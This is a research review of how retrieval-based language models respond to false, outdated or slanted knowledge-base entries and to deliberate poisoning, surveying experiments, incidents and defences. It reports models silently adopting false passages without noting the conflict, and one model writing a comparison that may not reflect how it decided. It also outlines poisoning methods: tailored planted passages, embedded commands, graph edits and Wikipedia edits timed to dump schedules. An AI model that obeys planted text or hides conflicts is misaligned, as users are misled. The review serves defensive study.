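When a false entry gets past a system's filters, the last safeguard is the model's own knowledge. To test this, researchers usually start with questions that the model answers correctly without any reference text. They ask each question again with a passage that gives a false answer, and count how often the model repeats it. A good test also includes questions that the model gets wrong on its own but could answer correctly from the passage. Otherwise, a model that ignored every passage would get a perfect score.

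### Convincing errors and obvious ones

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed with eight models that the way researchers write the false passage can reverse the result. The team first swapped one name for another, producing text such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". The models often kept their original answers, perhaps because the rest of the passage still pointed to Washington. The team then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting each contrary answer. When given only two such passages, ChatGPT kept its original answer in just 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%. When one passage supported its original answer and another supported the contrary answer, GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the subject was very well known.

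These figures measure the models' tendency to keep their original answers, not their error rate, because some of those answers were wrong. For example, one model named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal* from memory, and the contrary passage named the right one.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated the two cases in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer, then altered the answer in the document by set amounts. Altered doses ranged from a tenth to ten times the true figure, and a name like Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

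| Model | Followed a false document when its own answer was right | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o followed false documents about twice as often. A model can therefore follow fewer false documents without rejecting more corrections.

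The further a document's answer was from a model's own, the less likely the model was to follow it. In one example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg from memory as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the correct figure was 30 mg. It did not follow documents that gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it did follow those that gave 30 or 45 mg. A model is therefore more likely to catch a misplaced decimal point than a smaller error, which can still harm a patient.

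A model's confidence in its own answer also had a modest effect. When the probability it gave to that answer rose by 10 percentage points, the chance that it followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and the subject.

### Newer models and the wording of the prompt

Tests of newer models don't show a clear improvement. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models first answered from memory and then read that a new source disagreed, Claude and GPT-5.5 still switched about 85% of the time.

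The models may have treated the task as a reading exercise. Someone who writes "Marie Curie was born in Kraków. Where was Marie Curie born?" seems to want the answer Kraków. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, the share of answers that followed the false sentence fell to 6–71%, depending on the model.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) varied the instructions more systematically. It used 3,629 questions about news events, with a true and a false passage for each written by Gemini 3 Flash. The basic prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed. A "verify" prompt told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient, relevant and consistent, and to use it as the main basis for the answer. A third prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge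 if the two disagreed. The results below are for events before the models' training data ended. The figures for the third prompt combine separate results for events the models knew and did not know.

| Prompt | GPT-5.1: followed false passage | GPT-5.1: right with true passage | o4-mini: followed false passage | o4-mini: right with true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic warning | 42.7% | 92.3% | 33.9% | 85.8% |
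| Verify | 74.8% | 62.5% | 87.0% | 64.2% |
| Trust own knowledge | about 22% | about 92% | about 25% | about 86% |

Asking the models to verify the passage made them accept more false passages and often decline to answer when the passage was true. A well-written false passage can pass these checks, just as it can pass a sufficiency check. The instruction to rely mainly on the passage probably caused most of the harm. On a set of 902 later questions, that instruction alone made all five models follow false passages more often, and prompts that also asked for a check produced somewhat lower rates. The prompts differed in other wording too, so the experiment can't completely separate the two effects.

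On questions about events after the training data ended, GPT-5.1 followed 92% of false passages even with the basic warning. No model could answer more than 10% of these questions from memory. A model has little reason to reject a passage it can't check against its own knowledge, so it is most vulnerable on recent facts, which are a main reason for using retrieval.

Differences in questions and prompts make it hard to tell how much models have improved since 2024. On events it knew, GPT-5.1 followed 33% of false passages despite a warning, about the same rate as Claude Opus in ClashEval, which gave no warning. Newer models have since replaced these.

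### Whether models mention the conflict

If a model learned Warsaw in training but the database entry gives Kraków, an honest answer would mention the disagreement, or at least attribute Kraków to the database. Most of these experiments could not detect such an answer. Xie and colleagues had models choose between the two answers and "uncertain", and Lai and Huang told models to output only the final answer.

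In a small follow-up, Lai and Huang took 31 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly from memory and with the basic prompt, but on which it had followed the false passage with the verify prompt. They asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage, and then answer. In 27 cases it gave the false answer without mentioning its earlier answer or reporting a conflict. Some of the longer replies included arguments for the false claim. Because the researchers had picked cases in which the model had already failed, the result shows that it can adopt a false claim without reporting the conflict, but not how often it does so.

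In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) came closer to testing honesty. They established which of two answers a model believed by asking in several ways and checking that it rejected the alternative. They then told it to answer from its own knowledge and showed it a passage. GPT-5.2, which they added in a later version of the paper, gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it. This fell to 71.8% with an implausible contrary passage and 33.7% with a plausible one. The plausible passages came from datasets in which more than one answer was acceptable, so GPT-5.2 may have come to believe the new answer. Even so, it usually failed to follow the instruction to ignore these passages.

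In another task, the models read two contradictory passages and had to choose both passages' answers from a list of four. Scores ran from 0 to 100, rewarding the choice of both answers and penalising wrong choices. When both passages were plausible, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 and Qwen2.5 7B, a far smaller model, scored 60.2. GPT-5.2's greater knowledge apparently did not make it better at reporting a disagreement.

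Automatic grading can distort such results because the grader may also rely on its own knowledge instead of the text it is given. Sun and colleagues describe a reply that repeated a passage's advice to put motor oil on a sore tooth. GPT-4o only had to check whether the reply agreed with the reference answer, that people can treat a toothache at home, but it marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous. That objection is sensible, but it makes a faithful answer look unfaithful.

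### Outdated entries

An outdated entry was once correct, so it is likely to be plausible and well sourced. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and finding sentences in which a fact had changed. From these they generated about 96,000 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. In the prompt, they gave the model the current date and the date each passage was last changed, and told it to prefer the latest information.

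The table compares two types of prompt. Each prompt contained three passages, one of which had the current answer. The other two were either both irrelevant, or one irrelevant and one outdated.

| Model | Right, without outdated passage | Wrong, without outdated passage | Right, with outdated passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
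| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

One outdated passage more than tripled every model's wrong answers, even though the prompt contained the dates needed to choose correctly. The dates may still have helped, but every prompt included them, so the experiment can't show how much.

Sorting the passages by date had opposite effects on different models. Llama 3.1 70B gave 8.9% wrong answers when the newest passage came first and 19.5% when it came last. For Qwen, the figures were 34.7% and 11.7%. A company that chose the best order for one model could therefore make its system worse by switching models.

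Dates can also help during the search. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour recent documents, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%. But the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%.

A model can make an outdated statement true by adding its date. "In June 2024, the club's manager was X" remains correct after X leaves, and the date shows readers that the club may have a new manager. The models rarely did this. When the search found only an outdated passage, they often gave its answer as current, but when the search found nothing useful, they usually admitted uncertainty.

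All three models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle dates better. The test is also artificial in that its old and new passages are versions of the same article and read almost alike, while outdated web pages come from many sources.

Models may also fail to adopt a new fact because they have memorized the old one. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a model is more likely to keep its answer despite a contrary passage when the fact is changeable, and changeability predicts this better than popularity does. If so, models are least likely to correct the facts that most need updating. Jeripity Venkata did not find this pattern, but the questions in that study were mostly about films and books, where the facts rarely change.

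### Slanted entries

Because a slanted passage can be accurate, researchers can't measure its effect by counting altered answers. They have to ask the same question with documents that lean in different directions and compare the answers. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes such a test with four small open models. Software reorders the search results to control their bias, and the model must choose one option on a question such as how animal agriculture affects society and the environment. The forced choice makes any shift easy to measure, but the test can't show whether a model would have described both views or mentioned the slant if it could answer freely.

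Experiments on factual conflicts suggest that a slanted knowledge base could influence a model simply by containing more passages for one side. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its original answer 91% of the time when two of three passages supported it, but 50% of the time when only one did. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a contrary passage could influence a model as much as adding a carefully written explanation. A knowledge base with five articles from one side of a dispute and one from the other might therefore push answers towards the larger side, even if all six are accurate.

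However, models may treat political disputes differently from questions about film producers. Vlahos and colleagues measured only small differences between Wikipedia and Grokipedia, so an experiment with openly partisan documents would probably exaggerate the effect of using either encyclopedia.

### Trusting the base or overriding it

A model that always follows the knowledge base repeats the base's errors, but it can't benefit from corrections if it always answers from memory. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) measured both problems with questions based on Wikidata. For each question, they varied only the graph, making the statements needed for the answer correct, incomplete, wrong, or present in both correct and wrong versions. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

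With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that mainly followed the graph scored between 64 and 72 when it was correct, and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. A method called Astute RAG, which starts from the model's own knowledge, scored 40 and −8. For any fixed rule, the overall score depends on π, the share of entries that are right:

score = π × (score on right entries) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong entries)

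Following the graph typically scores about 70 when the entry is right and −65 when it is wrong. With those scores, if 97% of entries are right, following averages about 66 and Astute RAG about 39. The two tie when about 66% of entries are right, and below that Astute RAG does better. Following is therefore the better of these two rules on average for a well-kept knowledge base, but it doesn't protect people who ask about the other 3% of entries.

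Some methods try to avoid a fixed rule by measuring how much the passage changes the model's predictions. AdaCAD, for example, gives the passage more weight the more it disagrees with the model. Pham and Tran found that the disagreement was equally strong whether the model's own answer was right or wrong, so measuring it could detect a conflict but not show which answer was correct. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer from memory, a wrong entry produced wrong answers 20% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 70% with AdaCAD. When the entries were correct, AdaCAD had the highest score of any method.

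Lai and Huang's instruction to trust the model's own knowledge reduced false answers and did almost no harm when the passage was true. It may not resolve the dilemma, though, because most of their questions were about single events whose answers will never change, such as whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. In the same instruction, they told the model that a passage contradicting its knowledge was probably wrong. Like NOVA's rule about conflicting passages, this could lead to an outdated answer when a fact has changed.

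### Reliability scores and attributed answers

A better rule would consider how reliable both the model and the base are. Wu and colleagues tried the simplest version, which uses only the model's confidence. It ranks the model's answer with the document by probability among other answers given with documents, does the same for its answer without the document among answers given without one, and keeps the higher-ranked answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a false document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while errors from ignoring a correct one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The rule helped overall because at least half the documents in such a test are false. With a base that is 97% right, the extra errors from ignoring correct documents could easily outweigh the errors avoided.

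Pham and Tran's system also uses a reliability score for the base. The model writes down what it knows about the subject several times, and a small trained network estimates how likely each of these notes is to be true. The model then states both what the graph says and what it knows. Finally, another program estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and adjusts the answers that come from the graph:

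adjusted odds = original odds × (odds that an entry is right ÷ odds in the training data)

The system gives an answer only if its probability is above 50%. In the training data, one graph in four was fully correct, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose the system assigns an answer from the graph a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. If the operator states that half of the entries are right, which is odds of 1 to 1, the answer's odds triple to 0.75, a probability of 43%, and the system does not give it. If the operator states that 97% are right, the answer's odds become 24, a probability of 96%, and the system gives it.

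The system scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best rival. Its advantage was largest when many graphs were wrong and disappeared as nearly all of them became correct, so the owner of a carefully checked knowledge base would gain little average accuracy from using the system. The tests also gave the system the true share of correct entries, which real operators seldom know. For example, nobody has measured that share for Wikidata as a whole.

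The system did worse on unfamiliar material, where a reliability score for the knowledge base couldn't make up for what the model didn't know. On ClashEval's documents, it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, which Qwen usually got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the documents.

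Making a model state both the passage's answer and its own before choosing helps in itself. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with altered passages in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of questions correctly with an ordinary retrieval prompt, and 73.5% when told to override the passage if it conflicted with established facts. It reached 78.1% when it also had to write out both answers, identify the claim behind the conflict, and resolve it. Three Claude models gained between 2 and 5 points over the ordinary prompt.

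When Chen and colleagues inserted mistakes into the written comparison or cut it short, Gemini's accuracy fell sharply but Claude's did not. Claude may therefore have reached its answers some other way and written the comparison as a justification. A user who read the comparison would learn that the sources disagreed, which is useful, but might get a false impression of how the model decided.

A system can also leave the decision to the reader by adding a note about the conflict to its answer. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports that a system designed to do this detected conflicts better than a rival, scoring 88.7% to the rival's 58.6% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Adding such a note is honest even if nobody knows which source is right. It works best for readers who can check the sources, but a patient asking about a drug dose may not be able to choose between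 two numbers.

### How closely the errors resemble real ones

These experiments contain far more errors than a real knowledge base does. About 89% of ClashEval's test cases use an altered document, and Wu and colleagues caution that their rates don't describe everyday use. The rates apply only when a system has already retrieved a false entry.

The artificial errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Language models wrote many of the false passages, and Chen and colleagues point out that such text is smoother and more uniform than human misinformation. Many of the altered passages must still have contained useful material, because Gemini got 63.0% of Chen and colleagues' questions right with them and 44.7% with no passages. Lai and Huang's passages named no source, which removed a clue that a model could use to judge a real entry.

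Even the answer keys contain mistakes. An example in the ClashEval paper gives the Olympic speed skating record for 10,000 metres as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 kilometres per hour.

Real errors are often ones that people already believe. When Chen and colleagues inserted common misconceptions into the prompt, accuracy with an ordinary retrieval prompt was 15.0%. The test was deliberately severe, but it suggests that familiar falsehoods are harder for models to resist than random wrong names. Absurd errors can also get through, although ClashEval suggests that models tend to reject outlandish claims. Pham and Tran recall that in May 2024 Google's search engine repeated a forum joke advising people to put glue on pizza.

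The standard design also leaves out errors that the model shares with the knowledge base, because researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly. Shared errors produce no conflict for the model to report.

In the earlier illustration, 1,000 questions led to 21 wrong entries, and the model knew the right answer to about 18 of them. It would copy about 6 of those 18 errors at GPT-5.1's measured rate with the basic warning, about 13 at GPT-5.1's rate with the verify prompt, and nearly all of them at the rates Jeripity Venkata found for a single false sentence. The wording of the prompt could therefore matter more than another round of checking by the curators, if models resist real errors as well as they resist artificial ones.

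## Deliberate tampering: attack experiments, incidents and defences

Accidental errors are scattered across a knowledge base, and many affect questions that few people ask. An attacker can choose which question to target, write an entry for it and decide when to add it. So even if 97% of the entries are correct, a model using the knowledge base may give a wrong answer to a question that someone has a reason to target.

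### From a planted entry to a false answer

A planted entry has to get into the base, the search has to retrieve it, and the model has to believe it. The chance of a false answer is the product of these chances, each calculated for cases in which the earlier steps succeeded:

chance of a false answer = chance stored × chance retrieved × chance believed

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often research agents, which run many web searches and write a report, retrieve an altered page and repeat its false content. They simulated adding about 13 words to one public page to recommend something that doesn't exist. With an agent called Co-STORM, the search returned the altered page in 60.6% of runs, and the report named the made-up item in 50.6% of those runs, or 30.7% of all runs.

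A false entry that passes all three steps can reach everyone who asks the question it answers. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask that question and the model always repeats the entry. If editors fix the error after ten minutes, about seven people get the false answer. If the error is in a copy that the operator refreshes every 30 days, 30,000 people could get it.

### Planted passages

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker could add texts to a document collection but not read it or query the model. In the harder version, the attacker also knew nothing about the search software. The team used three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia or the web. For each collection, they took 100 factual questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five texts supporting each wrong answer. Across eight models, the system gave the chosen wrong answer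 to 88–99% of the questions.

A program counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared in the reply, so it could have counted replies that mentioned the answer only to reject it. But when Zou and colleagues checked the replies of five models by hand, the success rates were still 86% to 98%.

The size of the collections did not protect against the attack, because the search passed only five passages to the model. For questions on the smallest collection, 96% of those passages were planted. When the search returned more than five passages, genuine ones also reached the model, and the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only if the planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. This fits Xie and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 tended to give the answer supported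 by most of the passages it read.

The attack depended on the search retrieving the planted texts and the model accepting their false claims. In one comparison, the search always retrieved texts that made no false claim, but they produced the wrong answer in only 3% of cases. Texts that made the claim but were not tailored to the search succeeded in only 69% of cases because the search missed about half of them.

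A planted text can also contain a command to the model instead of a false claim. Zou and colleagues' version of this attack succeeded on 62% to 93% of questions, depending on the collection. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide for hospitals, hidden commands in web pages and clinical notes are often a more pressing risk than false training data.

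All eight models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The assumption that an attacker has write access matters more for a curated base. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish a web page that the collection will gather, or be an employee with access to a company's documents. An outsider would have none of these routes into a hospital's own collection of drug guidelines, and Zhang and colleagues say such access is often unrealistic for private or curated collections.

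Zhang and colleagues therefore limited their attacker to pages that anyone can add to. Platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three research agents retrieved, and the same few pages recurred across related questions. Adding the 13 words to the page retrieved most often put the invention into 22% to 37% of reports, depending on the agent. In a separate test on 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of reports named a supplement that doesn't exist. The team altered the search results before they reached the agent, so no real page changed.

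These agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and the researchers had chosen topics for which people rely on forums. Testing OpenAI's and Google's agents would have required posting false material online, so the researchers counted the agents' citations instead. Pages from these platforms made up 12.1% of citations in Google's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI's. Two products of the same type can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on editable material.

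### Planted statements in a graph

In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph. Their attacker could read the graph and add statements to it, but could not delete anything or see the model. For each question, the attacker added at most 20 statements leading to five wrong answers, using only things and relations already in the graph. For example, one added link between Manchester and England could make a system answer that the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in the United Kingdom.

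The scores below, which range from 0 to 100, are for 1,628 questions based on Freebase. They combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| System | Original graph | With random false statements | With statements chosen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
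| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |

The same number of random false statements did little harm, so an audit that only counts errors would miss most of the danger. Zhao and colleagues also report that the systems retrieved at least one planted statement for over 90% of attacked questions, but a planted answer came first in only 43% of RoG's results and 14% to 19% of the other systems' results.

In RoG, a small model trained on the graph produces the final answer. In GCR, that model only suggests answers and a general-purpose model chooses among them, which may explain why GCR resisted tampering better. However, Zhao and colleagues also found that models with stronger graph reasoning were more sensitive to planted statements, so a more capable model won't necessarily be safer.

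Retrieval was easier in the experiment than it would be in a full graph, because each question came with its own extract of about 4,200 statements and the team added the false ones directly to it. The experiment also left out human editors, who might notice if someone suddenly added several new locations to a film. An outsider could add false statements to Wikidata, but not to a closed graph.

Some systems build their graph automatically from a collection of documents. *KEPo* (2026) reports that ordinary planted passages work poorly against these systems because the passages form isolated clusters that the search ranks low. Attacks designed for graphs work better. According to *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), a single planted text can exploit the links in such a graph to affect the answers to several questions at once.

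An attacker can also tamper with a graph that outsiders can't edit if software builds it automatically. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated this risk for medical graphs built from research papers. An attacker could use a language model to write a false paper, and the software could then add its claim to the graph as a link between a drug and a disease.

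### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, which reduces the harm to readers of the live site. But developers usually work from the full copies that Wikipedia publishes, and a false edit present when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that the copying schedule was predictable enough for an attacker to exploit. They estimated that well-timed edits could get false material into the copies of 6.5% of English articles.

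The team compared the predicted copying times with 18 months of records of how quickly editors reversed changes, without making any edits themselves. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Many smaller Wikipedias were more exposed because their copying times were easier to predict.

The 6.5% is better understood as the chance that one well-timed edit to a random article ends up in a copy of Wikipedia than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could corrupt. Wikipedia blocks suspicious users and limits how fast they can edit, so nobody could attack every article at once. But an attacker who cared about one article could try again with the next copy.

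Carlini and colleagues studied training data, but a search index built from a Wikipedia copy, like the one Lewis and colleagues used, carries the same risk. Zou and colleagues cite the estimate as evidence that their attack is practical. However, it covers only getting a malicious edit into the copy. The search still has to retrieve the edit, and the model still has to rely on it.

### Vandalism and hoaxes

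Voice assistants repeated vandalised entries years before chatbots became popular. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer* describes how Apple's Siri answered "What is an Indian?" with racist stereotypes. The text apparently came from a Wikipedia edit on June 8, 2017. Users noticed the answer over a two-month period, and it linked to a blank Wikipedia page, so Siri was probably using a stored copy.

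At Thanksgiving in 2018, Siri showed an obscene picture when users asked about Donald Trump. The Independent's *Asking Siri for information about Donald Trump shows explicit image* traced the picture to an edit of his Wikipedia article. Wikipedia restricted editing of the article to administrators because vandals had been using compromised accounts. According to iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*, Apple responded by sending users to web results instead.

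In 2018, a panel in Google's search results listed Nazism among the ideologies of the California Republican Party. Google attributed the error to vandalism on Wikipedia. In January 2020, Siri called Israel's president, Reuven Rivlin, "the president of the Zionist Occupation State". The Jerusalem Post's *Apple's Siri calls Israel Zionist Occupation State* gives vandalism of his Wikipedia page as the likely cause.

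These systems seem to have copied text or pictures without a language model that could have checked them. A modern model might refuse to repeat a crude insult but would be less likely to reject a date that is off by two years. Users also report insults more readily than wrong dates, so the known incidents are a poor guide to how often tampering succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues recount how an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia invented hundreds of articles about Russian history. The articles looked like ordinary encyclopedia entries, and other editors did not discover the hoax until 2022, after more than a decade.

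Some recent tampering is aimed at language models. After an early version of the study by Zhang and colleagues appeared, moderators of several online communities reported that people were already posting material intended to manipulate AI answers. One of these communities, a Reddit forum about medical supplements, changed its moderation practices in response.

### Propaganda sites and the dispute over their influence

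The best-known case on the open web is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

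Both articles report on a March 2025 study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about the network's false claims and found that 33% of the answers repeated them. It argued that the network was "grooming" the models by publishing falsehoods in bulk so that they enter training data and search results.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputes this explanation. It tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts in April 2025, repeating each one in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other answers with links warned readers about the claims, but about a third presented the sites as part of conflicting reporting.

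All 34 links came from ten prompts about obscure claims, and none came from the three prompts about claims that well-known news organisations had debunked. The study therefore attributes the links to data voids, meaning subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and scoring rules, for choosing obscure prompts, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

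The Harvard study used only 13 prompts, and repeating them 32 times measures how consistent the chatbots are without covering more subjects. Both studies also asked about claims the network was known to spread, so neither 33% nor 5% is an estimate of how often an ordinary user gets a false answer.

The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will eventually be the main source on some subject that nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. Lawfare adds that a false story can reach chatbots without any plan to target them, once enough fringe sites have repeated it.

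The right remedy depends on which side of the dispute is correct. Developers should block the network's sites if bulk publishing is the main problem. If the main problem is data voids, other sites will fill them after the block, so reliable organisations need to publish on the subjects that have little coverage. A curated base has a comparable weakness on any subject for which it has one entry or none.

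The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the company CheckFirst reported in 2025 that Wikipedia articles in dozens of languages also had Pravda links in their references. A link may make the linked site look more reliable to readers and software, though it doesn't prove that the article repeats a false claim.

### Reviewing edits

Wikidata receives too many edits for volunteers to check them all. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) describes how a program can score the edits and flag the small percentage most likely to be vandalism for review. One early model used 47 features of the edit and its author, according to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which applies language models to the same task.

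*Wikidata Vandalism Detection* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that scored 0.92 in a public competition, meaning it would rate a vandalised edit as more suspicious than a sound one 92% of the time. This helps decide which edits people should look at first. But a detector that has learned from past vandalism may not recognise a believable false statement from a patient attacker.

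Carlini and colleagues calculated that Wikipedia could cut the vandalism in a copy by a factor of about five by holding it for a day before release and applying trusted editors' corrections, because editors make about 50% of their reversals within five minutes of the bad edit and 90% within a day. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a single malicious edit.

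The delay would make the information only slightly less current, since few facts change from one day to the next. But the 90% figure covers only edits that somebody eventually reversed. The invented Russian history would have passed even a one-year check.

### Restricting sources and filtering passages

An operator can limit a system to approved sources or block risky ones. Zhang and colleagues stopped Co-STORM from reading eight platforms with user-written content. This prevented the attack through those platforms and removed, on average, 2.1 of the 12.5 pages the agent retrieved per question. The reports' average score, graded by a model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

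Zhang and colleagues still conclude that blocking forums reduces quality. They argue that it removes genuine experience along with false posts, and that their grading method is not very sensitive to sources. Their conclusion is plausible for restaurant tips, but their measurements give it little support. For questions about drug doses, blocking forums might even improve the answers.

An approved source can also change. Carlini and colleagues studied image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, and found that some addresses had expired and were for sale. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The team looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. A company that approves a list of websites and never rechecks them has the same weakness.

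Filters try to remove planted passages after the search. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports detection rates of 95% to 100% for its own filter. Another filter, TrustRAG, also detected most planted passages, but it wrongly flagged 21% to 47% of clean ones when there was no attack and more than half during attacks. If attacks are rare, a filter like that could do more harm than they would, because it discards good evidence even when there is no attack.

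Some filters look for unnatural text because early attacks often produced garbled passages. Zhang and colleagues tested three such methods on their own planted text and found that the planted text was more fluent than genuine forum posts, so the filters would have removed real posts and kept the false ones. Asking a language model to check every retrieved page would have increased the number of model calls by 33% to 61%.

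### Cross-checking and provenance

Another defence limits the influence of planted passages that are retrieved. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes splitting the retrieved passages into separate groups, having the model answer from each group, and combining the answers. If two of ten groups contain a false passage, at most two of the ten answers can be affected. This makes it possible to prove that an attack will fail if the number of false passages stays within stated limits.

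*PRA-RAG* (2026) compares overlapping sets of passages instead. It converts each set into a vector and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors. If the search returns ten passages, for example, the system can form 45 pairs. With two false passages, 28 pairs contain neither of them, which is a majority. With three, only 21 pairs are free of false passages, which is short of the majority the method relies on.

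Both methods need several genuine passages for each question. An obscure fact may appear in only one article, so two planted passages would outnumber it. Cross-checking also fails if the genuine-looking passages all copy the same mistake, as when some Grokipedia articles copied mistakes from Wikipedia. A knowledge graph often stores a fact only once, so the system needs a second source to check it against.

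Provenance records show where an entry came from, who added it and whether it has changed. They are most useful for cleaning up after tampering. Wikipedia's public edit history let BuzzFeed News identify the user behind the Siri answer and find that the same person had changed the articles on Diwali and carbonara that day. Without such a record, a hospital that discovered one false entry would have to search its whole collection for others by the same person.

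A digital fingerprint, a code calculated from a file's contents, can show that the file has been altered. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten image datasets, the maintainers of six began to provide fingerprints. But harmless changes also alter the code. Of 2.9 million images still online in one dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals. A knowledge base that rejected every changed page would likewise lose many legitimate updates, so staff would have to approve changed pages again. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the original was true.

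### A graph as a filter on a model's output

A curated graph can also protect against tampering with training data. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated such an attack by replacing a tiny part of the training data with false medical articles. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data raised the share of harmful answers by 4.8%. Standard medical tests did not distinguish the corrupted models from sound ones.

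The team then filtered the models' output by checking the medical relationships in it against a biomedical knowledge graph. NYU Langone, the hospital where part of the team works, reports that this filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review gives its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five warnings was a false alarm. The filter works with any model and runs on ordinary computers.

False alarms would be more common in normal use, where harmful answers are rarer than in a test. If, for illustration, half of the test material was harmful, the filter must have flagged about 21% of the sound material. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 everyday answers were harmful, it would catch about 9 and raise about 209 false alarms. A doctor who saw that many warnings might soon ignore them.

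The filter also depends on the graph being correct and complete. It could flag a claim about a new treatment as misinformation if the curators haven't added that treatment, and it would pass a false claim if an attacker had planted a matching link. The attack that Yang and colleagues studied, in which false papers enter a medical graph, would therefore weaken this defence too. An attacker who corrupted only the training data would fail against a sound graph, so keeping the training data and the graph separate makes the attack harder.

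### Closed, openly edited and open-web sources

| | Closed curated base | Openly edited base | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add material | Staff, and suppliers whose data they import | Almost anyone | Anyone with a website or a forum account |
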